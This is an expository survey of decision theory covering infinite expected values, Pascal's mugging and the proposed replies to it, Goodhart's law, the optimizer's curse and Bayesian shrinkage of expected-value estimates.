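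If salvation is worth ω, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has roughly half the expected utility of wagering outright, and every mixed strategy is worse than the outright wager. The three bets that pay 10,000, nothing and −10,000 on tails are also ranked correctly. An infinitesimal probability of an infinite stake has a definite value when both are expressed as surreal numbers. For example, a 7/ω chance of gaining ω is worth exactly 7.

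The additional input is a specific number for every infinite outcome. Chen and Rubio imagine someone considering three gods. Zeus rewards his followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards only atheists and damns the rest. The person gives Zeus a probability of 50%, Athena 30%, Apollo 10% and no god 10%. If every reward is worth ω and every punishment −ω, following Zeus has an expected utility of 0.7ω + 10, and atheism has −0.1ω + 10. But if Apollo's reward is a sufficiently higher order of infinity than the other gods' rewards and punishments, atheism has the higher expected utility despite Apollo's low probability. Different probabilities can also reverse the ranking when all rewards and punishments are equal in size, so Pascal's argument needs evidence about which god exists.

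Hájek had considered surreal numbers and objected that they misrepresent Pascal, who regarded salvation as the best thing possible. If salvation is worth ω, something worth ω + 1 would be better. Chen and Rubio care less about fidelity to Pascal, and doubt that it is rational to think salvation plus an apple no better than salvation alone. A more serious limitation is that their theory covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, and they leave the Pasadena game to future work.

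Ord handles infinite sums with a related system, the hyperreal numbers, by treating the whole sequence of running totals as a number. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, and this sequence defines Ord's ω. Those of 2 + 2 + 2 + … are 2, 4, 6, …, or 2ω. One such number is larger than another if its running totals are larger from some point on. If neither sequence stays larger, the comparison depends on an ultrafilter, a device that selects which positions in the sequences count. For example, the series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals ω/2 + ½ with some ultrafilters and −ω/2 with others.

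Ord evaluates the St. Petersburg gamble by going through the payoffs 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, adding each one's contribution to the expected value. Only powers of two from 2 upwards can occur, and each contributes 1, so the running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, … The nth total is ⌊log₂ n⌋, meaning log₂ n rounded down, so the gamble is worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋. This number is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω, so even a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of a prize worth ω is better than the gamble.

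Ord acknowledges that adding the contributions toss by toss would give 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω instead. With these finer infinite values, the order of addition therefore matters even for a game whose ordinary expected value is infinite in every order. Ord's choice of order is also awkward because doubling every prize in the St. Petersburg gamble gives it a value of 2⌊log₂ ω⌋ − 2, which is less than twice its original value. Ord suggests that adding up the results by probability, from worst to best, may avoid such problems.

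Assigning this gamble any infinite value raises a further difficulty. Someone with a sure outcome worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋ should be indifferent to trading it for a ticket, but the ticket is certain to yield only a finite prize, so its owner will regret the trade. Ord's best guess is that in infinite cases we should give up the principle that no gamble is worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

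The table compares the four methods. Ord does not discuss the Pasadena game, so the entries for it in the last row show what the method would give if gains and losses had equal limits.

| Method | Additional input | Outright wager or coin toss first? | St. Petersburg game | Pasadena game | Altadena or Pasadena? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak expectation | Many plays as a guide to one | No ranking | No finite value | ln 2 | Altadena, by $1 |
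| Relative expectation | A pairing of outcomes | No ranking | Better than any sure sum | No price | Altadena, by $1, on the same coin |
| Surreal utilities | A number for each infinite outcome | Outright wager | Open | Open | Open |
| Hyperreal sums | An order of addition and sometimes an ultrafilter | Outright wager | ⌊log₂ ω⌋ | About ln 2 | Altadena, by about $1 |

None of these methods prevents a tiny chance of an infinite prize from outweighing every finite consideration. In both the surreal and the hyperreal systems, ω multiplied by one in 10¹⁰⁰ is still larger than any finite number. Only an infinitesimal probability could make the product finite. Chen and Rubio describe a man who will not sell a ticket to salvation at any price until evidence against the ticket changes his mind, and they infer that the probability he assigns to the ticket being good has become infinitesimal. But ordinary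 evidence only multiplies the odds by a finite factor, so it can't turn even a one-in-a-billion chance into an infinitesimal one. Ord accepts that the hyperreal theory is fanatical in this sense, and notes that sufficiently large finite stakes raise similar difficulties. Ord suspects that the answer lies in limits on how much people can be morally required to do, not in the values of the options.

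## Pascal's mugging and the replies that lower the probability

A finite stake can cause much the same trouble as an infinite one if someone can make it as large as they like. In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims that an enormous but finite amount of good or harm depends on a small payment. The claim is almost certainly false, but the stake is so large that paying seems to have the higher expected value. Most of the replies below keep the rule of maximizing expected value and argue that the mugger's story is too improbable to justify paying, or that refusing is equally likely to lead to something just as good.

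Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, introduced the case in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In it, a stranger demands five dollars from a victim. The stranger says that our world is a computer simulation and threatens to use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if the victim refuses.

### A short description of an enormous number

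The number is in Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each extra arrow stands for repeated use of the operation before it.

| Number | How to work it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3^3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| 3^^3 | 3^(3^3), or 3^27 | 7,625,597,484,987 |
| 3^^^3 | 3^^(3^^3) | A tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes |
| 3^^^^3 | 3^^^(3^^^3) | Start with 3 and replace it with a tower of that many threes, then repeat until you have done this 3^^^3 − 1 times |

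The threat exploits a standard way of assigning probabilities before seeing any evidence. Occam's razor favours simple hypotheses, and a method called Solomonoff induction makes this precise by treating each hypothesis as a computer program. A hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long has a prior probability of about 2⁻ᴷ. Each additional bit halves the probability, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million.

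This penalty depends only on the length of the program, not on how long it runs or how much it produces. A few lines of code can define 3^^^^3, so raising the number of victims from a hundred to 3^^^^3 lowers the probability very little. The rest of the story may need a much longer program, since it must specify another universe and a stranger with access to it. If that takes a trillion bits, the story's prior probability is about one in 10 to the power of 301 billion. But suppose the stranger threatens to kill only 3^^4 people, a number far smaller than 3^^^^3. 3^^4 is 3 to the power of 7,625,597,484,987, which has about 3.6 trillion digits, so the expected number of deaths would still have more than 3.3 trillion digits.

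One could also penalize hypotheses for the time and memory their programs need. Yudkowsky grants that this would solve the problem but doubts that it would lead to true beliefs. A program that simulated the galaxies as lights on a painted backdrop would need far less memory than one that simulated real galaxies, so the penalty would favour the backdrop.

Yudkowsky's practical concern was an AI built to reason this way. A person would laugh at the mugger, but a program that simply maximized expected utility would have no such reaction to stop it, and tiny differences between the probabilities of fantastic stories would determine everything it did.

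### Bostrom's dialogue

*Pascal's Mugging* (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, presents a version that requires no theory of prior probabilities. A mugger without a weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double the money the next day. Pascal refuses, even as the mugger raises the offer. The mugger then says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and has magical powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however generous. Pascal puts the probability at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶.

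Pascal values the ten livres in his wallet as much as one happy day. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would be worth one day in expectation, making the exchange fair. The mugger instead promises 1,000 quadrillion days, which are worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal gives up the wallet for an expected surplus of 99 days.

The mistake of Bostrom's Pascal, if he made one, was to commit to a probability before he knew the prize, which let the mugger name a prize large enough to outweigh it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, objects that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the original difficulty. He would readily put the chance that a random stranger has the powers the mugger claims below one in 10¹⁸, and he thinks the real difficulty begins with numbers like a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). But a lower probability would not have helped Bostrom's Pascal, because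 the mugger could have promised more.

Pascal might do better to name a probability only after he has heard the prize. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue to see whether this helps. Their Pascal puts the chance of actually receiving a promised x days of bliss at

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

Every promise then has an expected value of less than a millionth of a day. Pascal does not yet know how many days the mugger will promise, and he gives a promise of x days a probability of 2⁻ˣ. The mugger replies that if he promises x days, 2ˣ colleagues will silently promise the same. The factors 2ˣ and 2⁻ˣ cancel, so for large x each possible promise contributes close to a millionth of a day. Infinitely many of these contributions add up to infinity. Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 10¹⁸ that the colleagues are serious, but an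 infinite total divided by 10¹⁸ is still infinite.

Pascal can make the total finite again by choosing probabilities that shrink exponentially as x grows. But he would be choosing them after hearing about the colleagues, and only to keep his wallet. He could also refuse to assign any probabilities, but then he would need to explain why he assigns them to other uncertain events. Hiller and Hasan regard both moves as ad hoc, so they look for a reply that does not depend on the exact shape of the probability function.

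### De Blanc's theorem

Someone who uses Solomonoff induction has a problem even if no mugger appears. Every such story already has some prior probability, and it contributes to the expected utility of everything the person might do. The mathematician Peter de Blanc showed that the contributions need not add up to anything. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, treats the world as an unknown function that turns each input into an output, both of them whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and wants the expected utility of a new one, k. This is

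EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k)),

where f ranges over the hypotheses about the world, p(f) is the probability of each and U is the utility of the output.

De Blanc makes three assumptions. First, the hypotheses include every computable function (one that some program can calculate) that fits the observations so far. Second, the probability of each hypothesis is at least its own positive lower limit, which can be computed from the hypothesis's place in a list of all programs. Priors that fall with program length satisfy this. Third, the absolute value of the utility is at least that of some computable function with no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the expected-utility sum does not converge for any untried input.

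The proof uses hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. If all programs are listed in order, B(j) is the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for input k, leaving out programs that never finish. No computable function can stay above B, because for any such function some program in the list produces a larger output. For each program that finishes, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits all the observations but gives input k a utility at least as large as that program's output. The probabilities of these hypotheses can shrink only at a computable rate, so B overtakes that rate infinitely often. Infinitely many terms of the sum therefore have a size of at least 1, so the series does not converge, since convergence would require its terms to shrink to zero.

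Bounded utilities always have a finite expectation, so a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded. The later *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that keeps acting and observing. It shows that if utility has no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined. In that case, expected utility can't rank paying the mugger against refusing, or any policy against another.

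De Blanc discusses dropping the theorem's assumptions. The simplest change is to bound the utility function. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. A blog post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, gives an unbounded utility function whose expected value never exceeds 3, but the example depends on a specially chosen set of possible worlds, which the theorem does not allow. De Blanc is uneasy about one assumption in the later paper, that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. This is like supposing that people care about how their families appear to them and not about the families themselves. If utility depends on the world instead, the theorem does not apply, although the expected utilities may still diverge.

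Even when every expected utility is finite, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that should eventually act but always does better by waiting one more step. For example, if acting at step n were worth 1 − 1/n and never acting were worth nothing, utility would be bounded but there would be no best time to act. The paper rules out such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which means that events in the very distant future can make only a small difference.

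### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the mugger's claim is improbable because it would make the victim one of the very few people who can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others. *Pascal's Muggle* calls the resulting reduction in probability a leverage penalty, and Yudkowsky derives it by counting. Suppose that at most 10 people can share responsibility for any one decision about a person's fate, and that each person's fate can depend on at most 10 such decisions. A population of M people then contains at most 100M pairs of a decider and a person whose fate they decide. Someone who decides the fate of N others accounts for N of these pairs, so there can be at most 100M/N such people. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most 100/N.

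If a claim about N lives has a probability proportional to 1/N, the N cancels out of its expected value, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. This improves on the complexity penalty, which barely depends on N. But with a probability of exactly 1/N, the offer is still worth one life in expectation, which would be excellent value for five dollars. Yudkowsky imagines a victim who bargains the price down to a penny and leaves happy.

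The penalty also doesn't guarantee a finite expected value, because it limits the size of each term in the sum but not the number of terms. If the possible numbers of lives at stake are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and each number N has probability 1/N, then each possibility adds one life to the expected value. The result is the same infinite sum as in the St. Petersburg game.

Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties. A hypothesis with complexity K and N lives at stake gets a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ/N, so it contributes about 2⁻ᴷ to the expected number of lives at stake. With a suitable encoding of programs, these contributions sum to at most 1. De Blanc's theorem does not apply because the combined prior violates the theorem's second assumption. Some short programs produce outputs so large that dividing by N pushes their probabilities below any positive limit a computable rule could set.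 The total may still diverge if utility grows faster than the number of lives.

A penalty based on the number of people affected does not apply to Bostrom's mugger, who offers all the extra days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky's more general version counts events linked by cause and effect, which would make it improbable that today is the one day on which 10¹⁸ later days depend. Another problem is that onlookers have no power to save anyone, so they seem free to believe a mugger whom the victim must disbelieve on the same evidence. A defender can reply that being near such a decision is also very rare, but the penalty then depends on where people are rather than how much influence they have.

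The penalty also needs a justification other than making a sum converge, because a prior is supposed to express what is likely to be true, and wanting convergence is not evidence. Hanson's counting argument gives an independent reason for the factor of 1/N, but Yudkowsky has only a speculative account of how it fits with the complexity penalty, and he describes the problem as wide open.

### Evidence strong enough to convince anyone

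Yudkowsky's main worry about the penalty is that it may be too strong. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, and the victim gives this a probability of one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky and displays a giant image of himself at a control panel, while people in nearby streets scream. The victim still does not believe the offer, because overcoming those odds would take evidence about a googolplex times more likely if the offer were genuine than if it were not. Yudkowsky estimates that nothing a person could see in a century would favour one hypothesis over another by a factor of more than 10 to the power of 10²⁶, which is negligible by comparison. He calls such a victim a "Pascal's Muggle", after the Harry Potter word for people without magic.

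The same reasoning would distort science. A physicist might find simple equations that fit every measurement of dark energy but imply that our descendants could use it to support a googolplex lives. People alive today could then affect all those lives by preventing or causing humanity's extinction. The penalty makes such influence so improbable that the Muggle must reject the equations, however well they fit.

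The penalty is harmless for smaller numbers. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived so far share responsibility for whether it does. The leverage penalty gives this hypothesis a prior probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior would take 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain about a million bits every second. Looking around a room on Earth therefore provides enough evidence, as long as almost nobody in the rest of history will have similar experiences.

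The penalty also doesn't always stop the victim from paying. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. Seeing it raises the probability that the offer is genuine from 1/N to about 10⁹/N, and raises the offer's expected value from one life to about a billion. The victim then pays the five dollars while still practically certain that the mugger is lying. This is more sensible than ignoring the sky, and the size of the response depends on the strength of the evidence rather than on the number the mugger chose. Yudkowsky still finds it suspicious, because a person who saw the sky open would surely start to believe the mugger.

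But anyone who would begin to believe is open to a further argument. By Bayes's rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence.

If evidence that multiplies the odds of the mugger's claim by L would make it at least as likely as not, its odds beforehand must have been at least 1/L. No human being could receive evidence that multiplies the odds by more than 10 to the power of 10²⁶, so if any evidence a person could receive would be enough, the odds today are at least one in that number. This minimum does not depend on how many lives the mugger mentions, so if he names 3^^^3, the offer has an astronomical expected value before he does anything to prove his claim. A person who follows Bayes's rule exactly must therefore either pay the mugger five dollars now or remain unconvinced of large enough claims whatever the evidence.

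Yudkowsky chooses to break the rule because people can't work out everything their beliefs imply. In his view, if something happens that they had considered almost impossible, they should ask whether their original probability was a mistake instead of mechanically updating it. They don't have to do this in advance merely because they can imagine such an event. This is a fair description of how careful people react to shocks, but it is an incomplete defence against the mugger because Yudkowsky does not specify when someone should abandon a prior or what should replace it.

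### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan think Pascal overlooks that refusing the mugger, like paying him, has a tiny chance of bringing an enormous reward. Another stranger in the alley might have the same powers and decide to reward Pascal because he kept his wallet. This resembles the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, with other muggers in place of rival gods. On this view, the mugger misleads Pascal by drawing attention to the fantastic possibilities on one side and leaving out the equally fantastic ones on the other.

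Their rule allows Pascal to set aside an improbable outcome of one option if he can match it with an equally probable and equally valuable outcome of the other. It does not let people ignore small risks when the evidence favours one side. Driving a car has a slight chance of making climate change worse and an even smaller chance of making it better, so the two do not cancel out. Similarly, stepping away from a mugger makes it less likely at every moment that he will knock you out.

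The main dispute is whether it also favours one side in the mugger's case. An early comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post argued that typing a random string of letters could just as easily cause a catastrophe in some other universe, yet nobody avoids typing for that reason. Another commenter replied that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With stakes this large, even a faint correlation is enough to favour paying. In Bostrom's dialogue, if paying brings the 10¹⁸ days with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and refusing brings them with a probability 1% lower, the difference is worth exactly one happy day, the value of the wallet. Any larger difference would justify paying. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the two probabilities would have to match to an unimaginable number of decimal places to cancel out. Yudkowsky argues that they could do so only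 if some mathematical principle required it, and nobody has proposed one.

Hiller and Hasan answer that the mugger's offer is itself evidence that he is a fraud. A being that could create quadrillions of days of bliss would hardly need a stranger's wallet, while a fraud has an obvious reason to ask for it. If a fraud is a thousand times more likely than such a being to make the offer, hearing it reduces Pascal's probability from 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁻¹⁹, and the promised 10¹⁸ days are worth only a tenth of a day in expectation. This is a good reason to trust the mugger less than Pascal did. But a promise more than ten times as large would be worth the wallet again, unless larger promises are correspondingly stronger evidence of fraud.

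Pascal can keep his wallet as long as paying is no more likely than refusing to bring the reward, even if the two probabilities are not equal. Hiller and Hasan believe this holds from his perspective, but concede that he might have to pay if paying were more likely to bring the reward. The value of the wallet then hardly affects the decision, since the slightest advantage in fantastic prospects on either side would outweigh it. Ordinary stakes would matter just as little in every other choice he makes.

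Matching outcomes one by one also doesn't settle cases where both totals are infinite. The result then depends on how one pairs the outcomes, as it did with Colyvan's relative expectation, and here no coin or die provides a natural pairing.

### A reputation for paying

Someone who is known to pay muggers will attract more of them. A third commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that anyone could control such a person by making wild claims with big enough numbers. Most people would see this as a decisive reason not to pay, but repeated losses are not in themselves a problem for someone who maximizes expected value. By Pascal's figures, handing over each wallet yields an expected surplus of 99 days, so a hundred muggings would look like a gain of 9,900 days.

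The argument has more force if a reputation for paying changes the probabilities. Such a reputation attracts frauds, so any particular mugger is less likely to be genuine. But unless the number of frauds increases with the size of the promise, this lowers the probability only by a fixed factor, which a larger promise can offset.

Reputation matters more in Yudkowsky's version because the mugger there makes a threat, and a mugger has little reason to threaten someone who never pays. If powerful muggers exist and can tell who will give in, a firm policy of refusal may prevent some threats. The lives of 3^^^^3 people then count in favour of refusing as well as in favour of paying. Which consideration is stronger depends on how often such beings check a victim's reputation and how often they carry out a threat that has failed, and nobody has any evidence about either. If the mugger instead promises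 a reward, a policy of refusal has no such benefit and would also discourage genuine benefactors.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, another sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Russell (2022) has Pascal tell his friend Arnauld how he lost his wallet. Arnauld advises him to allow for the possibility that he has miscalculated his expected utilities, and the two discuss how far this would protect him from later muggings.

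### A mugger and a moonshot

All these replies treat the mugger's story as an ordinary long shot with unusually poor odds. Kaczmarek compares two offers in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* to test whether the odds are what people object to. In the first, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension. In the second, called Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for the same pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days.

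Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have the same expected value, but would refuse the first and accept the second, and thinks many people would do the same. If so, low probability alone can't explain the refusal. A successful spell would force people to rethink the laws of nature, while snow in Los Angeles, though rare, would not. Kaczmarek calls possibilities like the spell working outlandish and argues that a rational person may ignore them.

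Kaczmarek first considers a definition that measures how far each possibility departs from a person's best model of the world and ignores those that are too far away. But people are often unsure which model is correct. Suppose someone thinks two theories of quantum gravity are equally likely, and a device in their garage would destroy the world if the first were true and do nothing if the second were. The disaster is outlandish by the second theory's standards, but it would be mad to switch the device on. Averaging the distances across models also fails. Kaczmarek constructs a case with three possible events in which the average would allow someone to ignore two and stake everything on the third, even though the model that supports the third has a probability of only 2%.

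In the final version, an outcome is outlandish if it can occur only in models in which a person has very little total confidence. This gives the intended verdict on both offers. It also avoids turning people into Muggles, because seeing a hole in the sky would raise their confidence in magic enough that it would no longer be outlandish. But once a mugger has performed one such miracle, the rule gives no protection against him, however many lives he promises.

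Kaczmarek presents the rule as an alternative to ignoring small probabilities, but it still ignores small probabilities of whole models of the world, and some of the usual problems return. Suppose someone must choose between two outlandish bets with equal chances of winning, one paying twice as much as the other. If people may ignore outlandish outcomes but need not, they could ignore the larger prize, count the smaller one and choose the worse bet. Kaczmarek notes that forbidding people to count any outlandish outcome would prevent this, but is reluctant to go that far because magic is still a genuine possibility.

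The comparison does show that the mugger's power comes from being able to answer any lower probability with a larger number. To keep doing this, he eventually has to appeal to things outside the known world. The warlord could also be lying, as Kaczmarek admits, and her odds may be no better than the mugger's. But the number of sick children and the frequency of snow in Los Angeles limit what she can plausibly offer.

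### A mugging without magic

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) presents a version of the mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He argues from plausible facts about how long humanity might last and realistic estimates of the minuscule probability that everyday actions could affect its future. If, for illustration, the future could contain 10³⁰ lives, and buying the pint changes the chance of their existing by one part in 10²⁵, the expected difference is 100,000 lives.

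Most of the earlier defences have little effect here. The claim that humanity could survive for a very long time is not outlandish, and ordinary experience provides enough evidence to overcome the leverage penalty at stakes of this size. The stranger does not need to be trustworthy, because he is only pointing out facts that would be true even if he had said nothing. However, he cannot raise the stake without limit, because the size of the universe restricts how many lives there could be.

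The many-muggers reply still applies, because buying the pint might as easily harm the future as help it. According to Hiller and Hasan, Balfour's argument implies that an expected-utility maximizer should make even the smallest decisions for the sake of humanity's long-term wellbeing, although the mugger also suggests this could be a reason to abandon expected-utility theory. Hiller and Hasan accept neither conclusion. They think at least some of the remote effects Balfour describes are no more likely than their opposites, so the price of the drink would decide the matter. They recognize that the effects no longer cancel out if there is any evidence that an action is more likely to help the future than to harm it.

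## Why choosing the highest estimate selects for error

The mugger gets his way by naming a number large enough to give his offer the highest expected value. But ranking options by expected value can go wrong even if nobody exploits it. Each calculated value is only an estimate, and the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose estimate is too high.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. A later and better-known wording is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

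- Regressional: choosing options that score well on an imperfect measure also favours options whose scores contain errors in their favour.
- Extremal: strong selection leads to extreme cases in which the measure no longer tracks the goal, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register.
- Causal: someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything.
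- Adversarial: other people exploit the measure for their own ends, like the villagers in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The mugger's exploitation is adversarial, but the regressional problem arises even without a mugger. An expected-value estimate measures how good an option is, and picking the highest estimate selects on that measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional problem as the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to overcome, since Bayesian methods can correct for it, whereas extremal failures are harder to anticipate.

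### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for any option chosen in advance is right on average, but the highest of the three estimates is about 0.85 too high on average.

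This figure follows from the gaps between the errors. The difference between any two errors has a standard deviation of √2 and an average size of 2/√π, or about 1.13. The three gaps between pairs of errors always add up to twice the distance from the lowest error to the highest, so that distance averages 3/√π, or about 1.69. Because the errors are distributed symmetrically around zero, the highest is on average half that distance above zero, at 3/(2√π), or about 0.85.

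The overestimate grows with the number of options. The table also shows the effect of heavy-tailed errors. These follow the distribution with a = 2 from the earlier discussion of truncation, with 2 subtracted from each value so that the errors average zero.

| Number of options, all worth 0 | Average overestimate of the winner, normal errors | Average overestimate of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
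|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 54 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1,770 |

Comparing a million options instead of a thousand makes the overestimate only 50% larger if the errors are normally distributed, but more than thirty times as large if they are heavy-tailed. This is because the largest error in a big heavy-tailed sample can be far larger than the rest.

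The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) report in a correction that if the three true values are one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. If they are two units apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.21 and the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time. They had originally published average disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05, which came from a faulty simulation.

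If all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though it is worth less than it seems. But when some estimates are less reliable than others, the curse can lead people to choose the wrong option. Suppose a donor compares a well-studied project, known to be worth 5, with a hundred speculative projects that are in fact worthless. If the speculative estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest will average about 25, and the donor is virtually certain to choose a worthless project.

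### Shrinking an estimate towards the prior

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior probability distribution for the option's value. Ord illustrates the idea with intelligence tests. If someone scores 150 on a test where the average is 100, the best prediction for their score on a second test is between 100 and 150, because the first score was probably partly due to luck.

Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and the estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. Bayes's rule then gives

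corrected estimate = estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Rougher estimates shrink more toward the prior mean of zero. If τ = 1 and σ = 1, an estimate of 2 shrinks to 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1. If τ = 1 and σ = 1,000, an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to 1,000/(1 + 1,000,000), or about 0.001.

If the prior is accurate, this removes the optimizer's curse. Suppose the true values of three options have a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in their estimates. The highest estimate averages 1.20, but the true value of that option averages only 0.60. The formula halves the estimate, which gives the right figure. With the same prior, the donor's speculative estimate of 25 shrinks to about 0.25, well below the 5 units of the well-studied project.

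It is hard to know what the prior should be. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on the history of the idea, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did an overlapping paper published a year after theirs. A hierarchical model uses the whole set of estimates to infer how widely the true values vary. This works well for a hundred similar projects but helps little with a proposal unlike anything tried before.

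### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this correction to philanthropy in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticized estimating each charity's impact from a formula full of rough guesses and then giving to whichever charity came out highest. Coverage Critic (2019) points out that the post does not directly mention the optimizer's curse, though it addresses the same problem.

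Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between two restaurants. A new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more, but ranking by average score puts the new one first. A beer-rating website avoided this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. The same formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70.

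Taking rough estimates literally has strange results in charity. Someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit would have to walk past if they made a wild guess that the same money would save two lives through medical research. Charities would also have little reason to publish details of their work, since closer inspection might lower estimates of how much good they do. Karnofsky had met many people who argued that charities working against human extinction must be the best to support, because with so much at stake "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

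Karnofsky extends the argument to Pascal's mugging. Suppose experience suggests that the values of a person's possible actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that a particular action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is then

X / (X² + 1),

which is just under 1/X when X is large. The more extravagant the claim, the less it is worth. A person might think it cautious to assume that the claim has a 99.99% chance of being worthless, but that still leaves an expected value of 0.0001X, which increases with the claim. If X is a million, this method gives 100, while the Bayesian correction gives about one millionth.

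Good evidence can reduce the correction. A single estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1. If a hundred independent estimates with the same error average 10, the error in their average is only 1, and the corrected value is 5. This is why Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

Karnofsky does not recommend using the formula to choose charities. He doubts that anyone can write down a prior that captures everything they know, and thinks that trying to may be less accurate than relying on intuition. In practice, he prefers charities with strong evidence of doing a lot of good to those with weak evidence of doing far more.

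### Replies about expected value and the prior

Ord replied that Karnofsky's post had treated two questions as one, how to calculate expected values and whether to choose the option with the highest one. In Ord's view, Karnofsky was right to object to unadjusted estimates, but someone who adjusts them and then picks the highest is still maximizing expected value. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for GiveWell, answered that the practical objection was more general than Ord had suggested. Amodei argued that maximizing expected value might be the right goal in principle, but that explicit calculations are often a poor way to pursue it, much as simulating every particle on Earth would be a poor way to explain the Second World War.

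These positions are compatible, and neither is an objection to long shots as such. Shrinkage can show that a real proposal is much less likely to succeed than its supporters think. But the philanthropist's one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁵ lives was already based on all the evidence, so shrinkage gives someone who knows those odds no reason to refuse.

Ord also objected that neither a normal prior nor a log-normal one (in which the logarithm of the value is normal) suits cases like the mugging. He added that even ordinary health programmes do not fit a log-normal distribution exactly, because some do harm and others save so much money that their cost-effectiveness has no upper limit. Karnofsky thought these distributions were more reasonable for extreme cases than Ord did, and that most of his own argument did not depend on them.

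Whether more extravagant offers are worth less depends on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 gives a value above 1,000 a probability of about one in 10 to the power of 217,000. A leverage penalty would reduce the probability of a claim about 1,000 lives by a factor of only about 1,000. Someone with a normal prior has therefore almost ruled out large effects before hearing any evidence.

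The table shows the corrected value of two claims, each with a normally distributed error as large as the claim. The last three rows use priors with a minimum value of 1 and the tails x⁻ᵃ from the discussion of truncation.

| Prior | Claim of 1,000 | Claim of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Heavy tail, a = 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Heavy tail, a = 1 | 9 | 16 |
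| Heavy tail, a = ½ | 64 | 2,100 |

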